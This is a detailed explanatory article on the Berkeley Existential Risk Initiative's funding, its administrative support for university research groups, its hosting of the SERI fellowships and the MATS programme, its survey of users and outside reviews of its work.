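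The entry counts this money separately from the more than $7 million it attributes to Tallinn, but he provided most of it, and none came from the account started with BERI's $2 million. If the two figures do not overlap, Tallinn had given BERI about $8.6 million by mid-2022, or roughly half of its income instead of two-fifths. BERI still relied on him as a donor, although the fund had changed who judged its requests.

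The fund continued to support BERI, recommending about $6.7 million more in grants from late 2022 to 2026, not counting pledges to match other donations. Of the $3 million recommended in 2026, $549,000 was for BERI's general use and $1.4 million was for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a group whose grants BERI receives on its behalf. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, provided a large part of the 2026 money, so his donations now reach BERI through the fund as well.

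The fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 across all its rounds. The main round alone came to $63.64 million.

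## Fellowships and training run with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's early 2021 round, BERI received $347,000 for its work with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Professors and students had launched SERI in May 2020 to draw more people at the university into work on catastrophic risks. Its leaders were Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who had studied climate change for 30 years and had earlier worked on the role of computers in nuclear war. They met when Luby emailed Edwards to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. By 2020 the course had about 100 students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

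SERI was based at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, so it did not need a charity to give it legal status. For its first summer, it offered undergraduates $7,500 each to work on their own projects. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal, and scores of students did both. Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay for 10 to 20 projects, at most $150,000 in total.

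### Paying people who do not belong to the university

Stanford can fairly easily pay a summer stipend to one of its own undergraduates, because it already has her records and usually her bank details. It has no records for a student from another university. Before Stanford can send her $7,500, someone has to register her as a payee, collect a tax form and decide whether the money is a stipend or wages, since wages bring payroll taxes and minimum-wage rules. If she comes from abroad, Stanford also has to check what her visa allows and may have to withhold tax.

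The paperwork for one fellow may be no worse than for one supplier, but a supplier might stay for ten years, while fellows leave after ten weeks and the office has to register a new group the next year. If registering and paying each fellow takes three hours, thirty fellows would take 90 hours each year, more than two weeks of one person's time, mostly in May. Late payment also matters more to fellows. A company can usually wait six weeks for its money, but a student who has to put down a deposit on a room in June may not be able to.

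Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, noted in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) that SERI's summer programme accepted applicants from all over the world. The following year, SERI (2022) invited undergraduates and graduate students to spend ten paid weeks in Berkeley, about 40 miles from Stanford, working on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk or climate change. A Stanford office running the fellowship would have had to pay visitors to spend a summer in another university's town.

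The fellowship's later history fits this explanation. For 2025, SERI accepted only Stanford students. For 2026, CISAC, the Stanford security centre that had helped start SERI, took applications through the university's funding website and offered a stipend for the same ten weeks. Stanford could evidently run a summer fellowship itself when all the fellows were its students. SERI may have had other reasons to exclude outsiders, such as having less money.

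### Four sources of money for SERI

The Long-Term Future Fund, an early donor to BERI, gave BERI $60,000 in 2021 to spend on SERI. The money was for about a year of stipends and support for researchers, small grants to graduate students, a spring conference, future courses at Stanford, and part of BERI's own running costs. BERI calls its help free and did not bill SERI, but a donor to SERI was paying some of BERI's overheads, much as a sponsored project pays a fee.

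Gooen thought BERI was mainly useful as another way to fund "a large class of things that universities tend not to fund". He added that the most prestigious universities sometimes have the most restrictive rules. He had reason to be grateful to BERI, having used it to pay contractors for his forecasting project, Foretold.io, which he was confident he could not have done otherwise.

He guessed that a dollar given through BERI did somewhat more good than an extra dollar given directly to the group, because BERI's money typically bought part-time help that made the group's existing projects run more smoothly. That is plausible for an event coordinator but less obvious for a stipend, which is worth the same to a student whoever sends it, unless the university would send it late or not at all.

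SERI was not short of funds when Gooen considered the grant. Open Philanthropy already supported it, but both Open Philanthropy and BERI wanted it to have more than one funder. Gooen was concerned that if the Long-Term Future Fund simply trusted Open Philanthropy's opinion of SERI, the grant would add a second source of money without a second assessment of SERI's work. He asked a few people close to Stanford's effective altruism community and got "glowing reviews". They were well informed but hardly neutral, since that community had helped set SERI up.

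Tallinn provided $333,000 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $347,000. The entry *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* on Longterm Wiki, a website that copies grant records, lists BERI as the charity that received his money. Because the money was for general support, BERI and SERI could decide later how to spend it.

In spring 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for BERI to pay the stipends of SERI's summer fellows. Open Philanthropy dates the award to March, while Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates it to May. At the 2020 rate of $7,500 each, this would have paid for 28 fellows. A further $400,000 followed in June 2022, the month the Berkeley fellowship was due to begin, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*.

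Open Philanthropy had also given SERI $1.5 million over two years in January 2021, which Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes as money for student fellowships, research, a speaker series and faculty support. Stanford therefore already had money for fellowships when Open Philanthropy gave BERI $210,000 for the same purpose. The second grant may have paid for more fellows, but it makes most sense if Open Philanthropy knew that Stanford was poorly suited to paying people from elsewhere.

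### How MATS began

In late 2021 SERI started a second programme, Machine Learning (ML) Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS. It hoped to increase the number of people working on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to SERI MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, SERI believed that many capable people stayed out of the field because they lacked contacts who could mentor them, colleagues to talk to, or financial stability, or because they were unwilling to take the risk.

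The pilot had one mentor, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI earlier that year. SERI asked teachers of Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory AI safety course, to name promising participants, and then interviewed the people they named. Those who passed did a paid trial, reading material with Hubinger's guidance for 10 hours a week over six weeks (SERI MATS). At the end, each chose a piece of existing research from Hubinger's list and wrote a clearer and fuller version of it, according to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. Other researchers who liked one of the resulting posts could offer to mentor its author.

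BERI's two-month trials for contractors were based on the same idea. BERI could tell whether a web developer had fixed a page, but only somebody like Hubinger could judge the MATS scholars' work.

Those who continued spent two months on a research problem under a mentor, and SERI provided shared offices and housing. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for this in November 2021, in three grants to BERI. Much larger sums followed:

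| Award | Programme | Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | SERI summer fellowship | $210,000 |
| November 2021 | MATS, pilot | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | MATS, summer 2022 | $1,008,127 |
| June 2022 | SERI summer fellowship | $400,000 |
| November 2022 | MATS, winter 2022–23 | $2,047,268 |
| June 2023 | MATS, summer 2023 | $428,942 |
| November 2023 | MATS, apparently winter 2023–24 | $2,641,368 |
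| Total | | $6,930,705 |

MATS accounts for $6.3 million of this, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy recommended to BERI for CHAI over a longer period.

BERI shared the hosting with another charity, AI Safety Support, which received three grants totalling $1,538,000 for the winter of 2022–23, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*. BERI therefore received 57% of that round's $3.6 million. Open Philanthropy described BERI's share as connecting scholars with researchers in Berkeley, and AI Safety Support's as connecting them with "in-person alignment research communities", so AI Safety Support may have handled work in other places. The two charities also shared the next round.

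The programme grew as fast as its budget. By autumn 2022 it had gone from one mentor to the 17 listed in SERI's (2022) call for applicants for the winter round. MATS had 60 scholars and 15 mentors in summer 2023, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran the programme. The following winter round had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

If the November 2023 money paid only for those 63 scholars, it came to about $42,000 each, more than five times SERI's original stipend. Most of the difference presumably went to offices, housing, staff and mentors. MATS didn't charge its scholars or sell their time, so a donor had to cover the full cost.

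### From adding services to holding the budget

At CHAI, Berkeley paid the professors and students and provided the rooms, and BERI added an engineer or a coordinator where the university was slow. In the same 2021 round that supported SERI, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $48,000 through BERI for Cody Wild and Steven Wang to continue as CHAI's research engineers, which confirms that BERI was paying both of them by then. CHAI would have gone on teaching and publishing without them, but if BERI had stopped paying MATS's bills in the summer of 2022, the scholars would have had no stipends and probably nowhere to work.

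BERI acted roughly as a fiscal sponsor for MATS, holding and spending the money of a project that had no legal entity of its own. Open Philanthropy described this as support for BERI's "collaboration" with SERI, the same word it had used for groups that needed far less support. It did not itemise the spending, but as the charity that held the grants, BERI would normally have signed contracts with staff, paid the stipends and travel costs, and either rented the offices and housing or paid whoever did.

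MATS also suited a charity better than a university. Only 30% of the 60 scholars in summer 2023 were students, so a university could not have paid the other 42 or so as students. Postdoctoral posts for the 13% who already had a doctorate would have been a lot of trouble to arrange for two or three months.

Scholars from abroad added to the administrative work. SERI told applicants that people from countries in the US visa waiver scheme could stay for 90 days, and those with a business visitor visa for up to 180 days, though that visa might take much longer to get. Ninety days is enough for a two-month programme but leaves little room for an extension. Business visitors generally may not take a salary from an American source, though a host can cover some of their expenses. Whoever paid the scholars had to apply these rules correctly to each of them, and a mistake could have harmed a scholar's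 chances of returning to the United States.

This was a lot for a charity that had started with a part-time staff. BERI (2022) put its support for all its university groups since 2017 at over $4 million. The grant it received for MATS in November 2022 was about half that total, and it had to spend most of the grant within a few months. BERI had advertised for a deputy director in July, three months after the first million-dollar award, and the two were probably connected.

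### Who carried the risk

BERI's code of conduct and outside mediator were a sensible arrangement for a handful of contractors, since an illustrator who disappoints costs a charity only a few hundred dollars. But a residential programme needs someone on site to handle complaints about mentors and flatmates. Sixty people, many of them young and far from home, live and work together for weeks, and their mentors can greatly help or harm their careers. A university has an office for such complaints, however slow.

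Open Philanthropy funded MATS one round at a time, which made planning harder because landlords often want a year's lease and good staff want to know whether they will have a job in the spring. Applications for the winter 2022–23 round closed on October 24, and the award is dated November. If both dates are accurate, SERI was recruiting scholars before the grant was formally awarded. Open Philanthropy had probably given informal assurances, since it had funded every earlier round. But a charity that signs contracts based on such assurances needs reserves in case the funder changes its mind, and BERI's were small compared with a $2 million programme.

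BERI had less control over the programme than its legal position suggests. Its board could have refused to pay for a particular scholar or for the whole round, but in practice SERI's organisers chose the scholars, mentors judged their research, and Open Philanthropy had decided that the programme was worth funding. BERI could check that the spending was lawful and charitable. Its best means of influence was to stop the money, but that would have hurt sixty people who had done nothing wrong, so it was little use in smaller disagreements.

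BERI had more power over CHAI's requests than over MATS's, because it could turn down an illustrator without doing any harm. It also knew less about MATS than about CHAI, where its founder worked. But Andrew Critch, still BERI's president, was one of the 17 mentors on SERI's list in 2022, so he could see the programme from inside. If MATS paid its mentors, BERI may have been paying its own president, and the board would have needed to keep him out of any decision about it.

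Working through BERI let MATS begin within weeks, without founding a charity, finding directors or waiting for tax-exempt status. The organisers could find out whether anyone wanted the programme before taking on that work, and if the $195,000 pilot had attracted nobody, they would have had no charity to close. BERI presumably also spared them some payroll and tax work while they were finding mentors.

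A programme has less reason to stay with a host as it grows. With 60 scholars twice a year and a budget of several million dollars, MATS could afford its own finance staff, and every contract that went through BERI or AI Safety Support needed another organisation's approval. Having two hosts also meant two payrolls and two sets of accounts for one team.

By then the programme was no longer linked to Stanford, and BERI, a charity that existed to help university groups, was co-hosting it without a university's backing. The organisers called it "MATS, formerly SERI MATS" after the summer of 2023. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* records the $2.6 million as support for BERI's collaboration with AI Safety Support and does not mention SERI.

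MATS later set up its own organisation. The exact date is unclear, but BERI was still receiving funding for MATS in November 2023, so the split probably came after that. The reasons are also unclear, though the most likely one is MATS's size. Independence would also have let MATS apply to funders in its own name and choose a board that knew the field, but it would have had to handle its own payroll, insurance and tax returns.

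## Open applications and support for many small groups

MATS was by far BERI's largest project, and most of BERI's other clients were very different. Many of the groups that joined after 2020 seem to have been a professor and a few students who needed some software, a trip or a part-time assistant. BERI found such groups by inviting applications every year from 2020 to 2023.

### From acquaintances to applicants

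Sawyer Bernath joined BERI in mid-2019 and took over from Critch in early 2020. Until then, BERI had worked mainly with CHAI, FHI and CSER. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 to find new partners, and a few months later, on May 6, 2020, BERI invited applications from any university-affiliated group or individual researcher with a "long-termist" project, meaning one aimed at humanity's long-run future. Universities had just closed their buildings because of COVID-19, and BERI offered to help researchers "try out new ways of getting things done".

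In BERI's first years, who got help depended heavily on personal connections. The open call partly corrected this weakness by letting researchers apply even if nobody at BERI had met them. But BERI posted its calls on the EA Forum, whose readers mostly knew the field already, so a robotics professor with no friends there might never have heard of them.

BERI tried to stay open to people outside effective altruism. Its executive director wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that collaborators did not have to identify with the movement, and worried that some would hesitate to get in touch if BERI adopted the label. In 2023 BERI dropped the word "longtermist" from its call and asked instead for research that "aligns with BERI's mission".

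### What a group could ask for, and who decided

Each of the later calls stayed open for six or seven weeks. In 2021 BERI offered to make the usual purchases for the winners, hire experts and provide an Uber account for travel. Some of these services are small. With the Uber account, for example, a visiting speaker can take a ride from the airport without keeping the receipt, and nobody in the department has to fill in a claim, because BERI gets the bill.

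In 2023 BERI advertised for "trial collaborators". Its tax return for that year, as summarised by the non-profit data website Cause IQ, lists a trial programme beside the main one and describes it as smaller and more exploratory, with a wider variety of research groups. BERI had tried out its contractors in much the same way since 2017. The trial limited what BERI could lose on a group whose work disappointed it, and the groups risked very little apart from getting used to help that might stop.

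Hiring is the most substantial service. In April 2026, for example, BERI was looking for an assistant for Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton, to work remotely for 10 hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The initial six-month term would cost between $9,100 and $13,000. A university could create such a post, but assigning it a pay grade and advertising it would take too much work relative to the pay. BERI expected to extend the job if the fundraising succeeded, so the lab would have a free assistant for as long as donors funded the job.

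BERI's core staff seem to have decided on most requests themselves. The board receives a report every quarter, according to BERI's 2026 advertisement for a deputy director, and that is too seldom for it to approve small purchases such as laptops. Until the spring of 2023, Bernath was the only core staff member and so probably decided on nearly every request alone. This must have been quick, as BERI had promised, but it also meant that nobody else checked whether repeated requests from a popular professor were as useful as a newcomer's first request.

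BERI does not explain in its calls for applicants how a collaboration ends. A group that only wanted purchases could presumably stop asking, and BERI could let a trial lapse without a dispute. Ending a collaboration is harder when BERI employs someone who works in the lab every day, because that person loses a job. In the best-documented cases, the partners left for their own reasons: FHI closed, the Centre for the Governance of AI moved its business to another charity, and MATS became independent.

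### Small grants for single professors

Donors often earmarked grants for work with one professor, and Open Philanthropy did so many times. In a typical case, it awarded BERI $40,000 in April 2022 to collaborate with David Krueger at Cambridge, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy now lists a grant of $140,050 for the same purpose and notes that it updated the amount in August 2023. This is most likely the first grant after an increase, though it could be a second one. Either way, the increase suggests that the funder was satisfied, or at least that Krueger's group had found more uses for the money.

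Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University, led a project to build a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models. Open Philanthropy awarded BERI $40,000 over three years for this work, in a grant that Longterm Wiki dates to June 2022. Open Philanthropy did not itemise the award, but datasets of this kind often consist of questions and answers that people have to write and check, so the project may have needed to pay many helpers for a few hours each. Paying forty people $300 each, for example, is a nuisance for a university payroll office, for the same reasons as paying visiting fellows, but a small charity can pay them by invoice.

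Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT got even less, $30,000 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy. Sums like these cannot support a research group, and the donors did not intend them to. When Open Philanthropy paid BERI to help Anca Dragan's laboratory, it also supported the same work with a separate gift to the university. Dragan could then use the university's money for students and BERI's for things the university handled poorly.

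BERI's work on AI standards began in the same month as the Krueger grant but was on a different scale. After a first grant in April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 in 2024 for BERI to help develop risk-management frameworks for AI and analyse standards. These frameworks help companies decide which harms to look for in an AI system, how to test for them and who has to act on the results. Standards bodies write them with help from outside experts. Open Philanthropy also funded related work at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at Berkeley.

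The main person behind this work appears to be Tony Barrett. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he was director of research, lists him as a senior policy analyst at BERI and a non-resident fellow at the Berkeley centre. In October 2022 he advertised for a research assistant to help develop AI standards. BERI employed him directly and the university supplied an affiliation, so BERI did much more here than buy things for a professor. BERI's tax return lists his 2023 pay as $191,652. At that rate, $713,000 would cover him for less than four years, or him and an assistant for perhaps two and a half.

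This arrangement makes BERI accountable for more of the work it supports. A charity that pays for a paper's typesetting is not usually blamed for its conclusions, but a company or government that objects to a standard BERI's own analyst helped write can complain to BERI. BERI's two administrators would not be the right people to defend the content.

### Counting the support

BERI gave a running total in each of its yearly calls:

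| Call | Support for university groups since 2017 | Universities it named |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | over $1 million | Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
| April 2021 | over $2 million | Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
| May 2022 | over $4 million | Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT |
| July 2023 | over $6 million | Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT |

The second million took one year, compared with about three for the first. BERI had 14 university collaborations when it ran its survey in January 2022. Bernath counted 22 groups that July, and by January 2024 there were 37. BERI took on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year.

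BERI's support was uneven. Between the 2021 and 2022 calls, it spent very roughly $2 million on about 14 collaborations, an average of some $140,000 each. Bowman's project received less than a tenth of that per year. A few large clients, certainly including CHAI, must have used most of the money, and a typical small group probably cost BERI no more than a few thousand dollars a year.

The figures for 2026 are much larger. In April BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. On its new homepage, it claims over $33 million in "program spending" since 2017, more than 550 people supported, and over 150 groups and projects. Further down the page, two versions of the same paragraph give the number of groups as over 115 and over 105. BERI most likely updated some of the text and forgot the rest. The 150 may also include groups that have left, while the April figure covers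 only active ones.

BERI's figures of $6 million and $33 million, from less than three years apart, almost certainly measure different things, so the increase is not simply growth in its spending on universities. Until 2023 BERI counted its "administrative and operational support" for university groups. The $33 million is program spending, which in a charity's accounts covers everything spent on its purposes except management and fundraising, so it should include the grants BERI made with Tallinn's money. Those grants came to at most $6.4 million for organisations by 2022, and about $0.8 million for individuals.

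The larger total should also include MATS, but the smaller one probably did not, at least not in full. BERI's count rose by about $2 million between May 2022 and July 2023, which is less than the roughly $3 million Open Philanthropy awarded for the two MATS rounds in that period, even before counting the other groups. The university support, the two kinds of grants and all $6.3 million for MATS add up to $19.5 million. The remaining $13.5 million or so would be BERI's spending on everything else since the summer of 2023, which is plausible for a charity of its present size.

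BERI also now uses the word "collaboration" more broadly. An older homepage called working with university research groups its "primary focus". The 2026 page lists policy work and educational initiatives alongside research, and fiscally sponsored projects alongside university collaborations. A sponsored project may involve no university and may pass its whole budget through BERI, while a university group may ask for only a few books a year. Each can count as one of the 115 collaborations, so the increase from 37 in January 2024 reflects both a change in what BERI does and growth in its original service.

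BERI also wrote that it "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", which could mean money it received or money it paid out. If it received this sum, its income had grown only modestly from $7.27 million in 2023. If it paid the money out, grantmaking had become a large part of its work again. In 2024 it made only about five grants, worth nearly $2.1 million, according to Impala, a website for charities looking for funders. MATS Research, which MATS's staff set up, was among the largest recipients with $1.5 million, so BERI was probably handing over what it still held for the programme. If so, MATS separated from BERI mostly in 2024.

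### The people who do the work

BERI advertised for a deputy director in July 2022, and Elizabeth Cooper started about nine months later. Until then, Bernath was the only member of the core team, handling 22 groups and the finances of two MATS rounds. BERI's 2023 tax return lists 30 employees, but nearly all worked in a research group or for MATS.

They were not subject to university pay grades, and they often earned more than Bernath, who was in charge. Lucido Data, another compiler of tax returns, lists a senior policy analyst at $205,000, two machine learning engineers at $182,000 and $151,000, and a co-director of MATS at $155,000. Bernath received $134,116.

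In October 2024 Cooper published a breakdown of her previous twelve months, taken from the detailed time records that BERI's staff keep. The 2026 advertisement for a deputy gives the division BERI expects by the end of a new person's first year:

| Task | Cooper, 2023–24 | New deputy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support of collaborations | 35% | 35% |
| General management and administration | 23% | 25% |
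| Finance | 15% | 15% |
| External communications | 8% | 10% |
| Professional development | 5% | 5% |
| Everything else | 14% | 10% |

Direct support means check-in calls with the groups, hiring rounds, purchases, payments and reimbursements. In a 40-hour week, 35% is 14 hours, or about 23 minutes for each of the 37 groups BERI supported in January 2024, though Bernath helped too. The remaining 65% is work that other offices do for a university department, such as preparing an audit, approving credit card payments and calculating how many months the money will last. The groups don't see this work, but BERI has to do it before it can buy anything for them.

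Cooper logged 80 tasks in two weeks, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours. She estimated that she spent half her time on known deadlines and half on new requests, new ideas and jobs that had piled up. If BERI filled her week with planned work, researchers with urgent requests would have to wait, as they would at a university.

Fourteen hours a week spread over 115 collaborations would leave about seven minutes for each, and BERI plans several more appointments within a year. The work has also become harder. According to the 2026 advertisement, it involves international payments, contracts under several countries' laws, and employers of record, which are firms that act as the employer abroad. The deputy is also expected to learn the rules of AB 5, a California law that makes it difficult to treat a worker as a contractor.

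Cooper is now BERI's executive director. In October 2024 she was still Bernath's deputy, though already looking for a deputy of her own, and by the spring of 2025 Cause IQ listed her as executive director. Bernath therefore ran BERI for almost five years. BERI advertised for a deputy again in 2026, so either the 2024 search failed or the person it found did not stay. This time BERI wants a successor to Cooper who could run the organisation alone within one to two years, and the salary is $110,000 to $150,000.

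BERI's dependence on one or two people is a risk for the many groups it supports. In March 2025 California's registry of charities listed BERI as delinquent, according to Cause IQ, and the change of director may have contributed. That status bars a charity from operating or raising money in the state. The usual cause is a late form or fee rather than misuse of money, and BERI was still operating a year later, so it presumably fixed the problem. But an unfinished form at BERI could have held up all the groups that rely on it to handle their paperwork.

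### Who paid for a free service

The EA Forum's entry on BERI lists the charity's income by donor up to July 2022:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | over $7 million |
| Open Philanthropy | over $3.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $1.6 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $100,000 |
| Other donors | about $5 million |

The total of about $17 million overstates what BERI had for its main work. Tallinn's share includes $5 million that he gave in December 2017 for BERI to pass on. Subtracting all the grants BERI made to organisations and individuals leaves roughly $10 million for the research groups, the core staff and the reserves.

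Open Philanthropy's share, however, looks too small. Its awards dated up to June 2022 total at least $4.5 million. The entry probably leaves out the $1.4 million Open Philanthropy awarded that spring for MATS and SERI's summer fellows, perhaps because the money had not yet arrived.

The $5 million from others is hard to break down because BERI names a donor only with explicit permission. Its transparency page combines gifts from all unnamed donors into one total per year. According to the page, BERI is also registered with the Dutch tax authority as a public benefit organisation, which generally lets people in the Netherlands deduct their gifts.

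Tax returns often don't show who decided to make a grant, only which organization sent the money. Grantable counts $19.6 million in grants to BERI from nine grantmakers between 2020 and 2024, of which $12.9 million came from donors' accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the most likely source of most of the money, because its awards to BERI in those years totaled roughly $10 million.

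Only $320,000 of that $10 million, about 3%, was free for BERI to use as it liked. Open Philanthropy gave it general grants of $150,000 and then $100,000, and later added $70,000 so that BERI could admit more university groups in 2024. Longterm Wiki dates the last grant to October 2023. The rest of the $10 million was for CHAI, MATS and other named projects.

Krueger had a donor, so BERI only had to spend the money well. A lecturer new to BERI who applies through an open call without a donor has to be supported from BERI's general funds, which also pay the core staff. The $70,000 would give ten such groups $7,000 each, enough for a few laptops and a conference trip. The open programme, the part of BERI's work closest to its original idea, therefore depended on the smallest and least certain part of its income.

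BERI reported $279,826 from services on its 2023 tax return, about 4% of its income. Some of this may be fees from projects that BERI sponsored, which would be consistent with its promise of free help to universities.

### The FTX money

The Future Fund, the smallest donor in the table, caused the most trouble. It gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022 after letting his trading firm use customers' deposits. American bankruptcy law allows those who wind up a failed company to demand back some of the gifts it made beforehand, even from charities that accepted them in good faith. The charity then has to find the money even if it has already spent the gift.

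In February 2024 BERI announced on the EA Forum that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. It posted there because many readers might face similar demands. The $100,000 figure is for July 2022, and BERI may have received more in the four months before FTX collapsed.

The exchange's customers had a better claim to the money than any research project. A recipient could have argued for keeping part of it, because some of the exchange's profits may have been honest and a laptop that a student has used for a year is worth little to the people who lost their savings. But no charity could tell which dollars were honest, and a long legal dispute could have cost BERI more than the grant was worth.

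BERI could afford the repayment. If it was $100,000, it equalled about 1.4% of BERI's income for 2023, and BERI ended that year with assets of nearly $7 million, though much of this must have been for named projects. The loss of a rich prospective donor may have hurt more. Any researchers the grant had supported benefited from having BERI in between, because BERI had received the money and so had to deal with the bankrupt company's lawyers.

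## Evidence on whether the support made a difference

BERI had worked with university groups for almost five years before it published any figures on what its help had achieved. In January 2022 it sent an anonymous survey to 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 (48%) replied. BERI chose mostly people it had helped recently (47 of the 58 had received help in 2021) and added some it had worked with especially closely before then.

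On average, respondents thought that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would probably not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time or effort. BERI apparently either made no difference to the remaining 11% or hindered them.

BERI also asked what share of projects it had made slower or more difficult, and reported an average of 1%. Five people skipped the question. Of the 23 who answered, 22 said none and one said 20%, which averages 0.87%. The reported harm therefore comes entirely from one person's answer.

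At face value, BERI's help made a difference to nearly nine in ten projects. The larger group, projects that would have started later without that help, is the hardest to interpret, because a delay of an afternoon counts the same as a delay of a year.

### Problems with the averages

Thirty people did not reply, some probably because they were busy and others perhaps because they had received too little help to have an opinion. If none of their projects had depended on BERI, the average across all 58 people would be 17% instead of 35%. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but the true figure could easily be between the two.

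The survey favoured recent users, whose answers are probably more accurate because people remember last year's help better than help from 2018. But researchers who tried BERI once, were disappointed and never asked again were less likely to get the survey.

BERI averaged its collaborators' answers without weighting them by number of projects. Suppose Ann had one project with BERI, which would not have happened without it, and Ben had twenty, two of which would not have happened without it. Ann would answer 100% and Ben 10%, so the average would be 55%, although only three of the 21 projects (14%) depended on BERI. BERI acknowledged in a footnote that its summary assumed the same number of projects for every collaborator, "which is not the case".

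Respondents gave percentages rather than numbers of projects, so nobody can correct the result. The error could go either way. A large group such as CHAI probably brought BERI many small jobs that it would have done without BERI's help, so counting by project would probably lower the 35%. Two people in the same group may also have had the same project in mind. Respondents decided what a project was, so a box of laptops and an engineer's year of work may each have counted as one.

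### What users of a free service will say

Respondents had some reason to be generous. They paid nothing, they presumably wanted the help to continue, and good results would make it easier for BERI to raise money for them. Half of the ten published comments about what people liked praise "my contact at BERI". This was probably Sawyer Bernath, BERI's only core employee at the time, who would also have been the obvious person to read the replies. Anonymity made criticism easier, but respondents may still have wanted to be kind to a responsive contact.

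Honest respondents could also have been wrong. Someone who had always sent purchases to BERI would not know how long the university would have taken to handle them. People also easily forget a problem that somebody else solved before it reached them, which would lead them to understate BERI's help.

It might have been better to ask whether the group would have preferred BERI's help or the money it cost, paid into its university account. A researcher could truthfully say that a project would not have happened without BERI and still have preferred the money.

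The comments support BERI's claim to be fast. Several people mention quick replies, and one adds that BERI required "very little admin time". Another doubted whether they could have set up their organisation without it. Of the four comments about what people disliked, one was a wish for more of BERI, one was from somebody who could think of nothing, and two were complaints. One respondent found BERI's advice "generally 90% good" but thought that following their own intuition would sometimes have been better. The other had left an organisation, no longer qualified for BERI's help and had to move their operations elsewhere. This bears on the 35%, because it means that at least one of BERI's users found another organisation to do the work. BERI omitted one further comment because it could not anonymise it.

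BERI also used the survey for recruitment. It linked to the results in its May 2022 call for collaborators and still described them as "recent" in its July 2023 call. BERI deserves some credit for publishing the complaints and the 20% answer in a document it showed to applicants.

### An outside reviewer

BERI has had little attention from outsiders, according to Timelines Wiki. The main exception is Larks, a pseudonymous donor who reviewed AI safety organisations every year for six years and announced the end of the series in *Larks's Quick takes* (2022).

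The reviewer normally judged organisations by the papers they had published that year. This could not work for BERI because it helps other people write papers and, according to the reviews for 2020 and 2021, did not much mind whether they acknowledged it. The reviewer therefore judged BERI on whether the idea was sound and the people were good, much as Nick Beckstead had in 2017.

The 2020 and 2021 reviews were favourable. The reviewer put each final donation decision into a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own view first. In 2020 the reviewer found BERI very promising, because it could strengthen academic research while keeping a focus on the mission that direct grants might lose, and expected to donate. The one concern was that BERI was "something of a one-man operation" run by Bernath, whom the reviewer hardly knew. In 2021 BERI would probably have been the reviewer's second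 choice, after the Long-Term Future Fund, but the reviewer admitted to many unnamed conflicts of interest and did not want readers to treat this as a recommendation.

The 2018 review originally included a section on BERI, but BERI asked for its removal after publication. The reviewer reluctantly agreed and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. BERI may not have wanted donations from the public that year, since Tallinn was its main donor, but the removal left readers with one fewer outside opinion. The reviewer showed BERI drafts of the later reviews before publishing them.

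The 2021 review contains the most useful criticism, although it was not presented as criticism. The reviewer thought BERI seemed very unlikely to refuse a request from a group it had accepted unless the request was something like illegal, so it was selective about groups but hardly screened their projects. In 2017 BERI had planned to check each task for its impact and for whether somebody else would do it. If the reviewer was right, BERI had largely stopped asking what would happen without its help before taking on a task, when the answer was easiest to get, and instead asked a sample of users afterwards.

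Larks stopped reviewing because the reviews took too much time, because of conflicts of interest, and because large donors had made small ones less important. Larks argued that if Open Philanthropy or FTX already supported a large organisation, a small gift would mostly replace their money, and if they had turned it down, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. This argument is reasonable for an individual donor, but if other reviewers accept it too, the only people left to judge a charity like BERI are its largest funders.

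### What renewed grants show

Several of those funders gave repeatedly. After its first grant for CHAI in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave BERI two more for CHAI in 2019 and general grants in 2020 and 2022. The repeat grants suggest that nothing had gone badly wrong. Open Philanthropy could have sent all its CHAI money through the university, as it did with other grants, so its return to BERI suggests that it found the arrangement useful.

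Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its grants add little evidence. It explained the 2022 general grant by describing BERI's services and noting that the grant fell within its work on risks from advanced AI. This explains why it would consider BERI but doesn't show what BERI's support achieved. The note on the larger 2019 renewal for CHAI is similar, and Open Philanthropy disclosed that BERI's staff reviewed it before publication. For the $70,000 that enlarged the 2024 intake, Open Philanthropy repeated BERI's own argument that its services are hard to get through a university. Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had expected in 2017 to have a sense of BERI's usefulness within a year or two, but none of these notes includes such an assessment.

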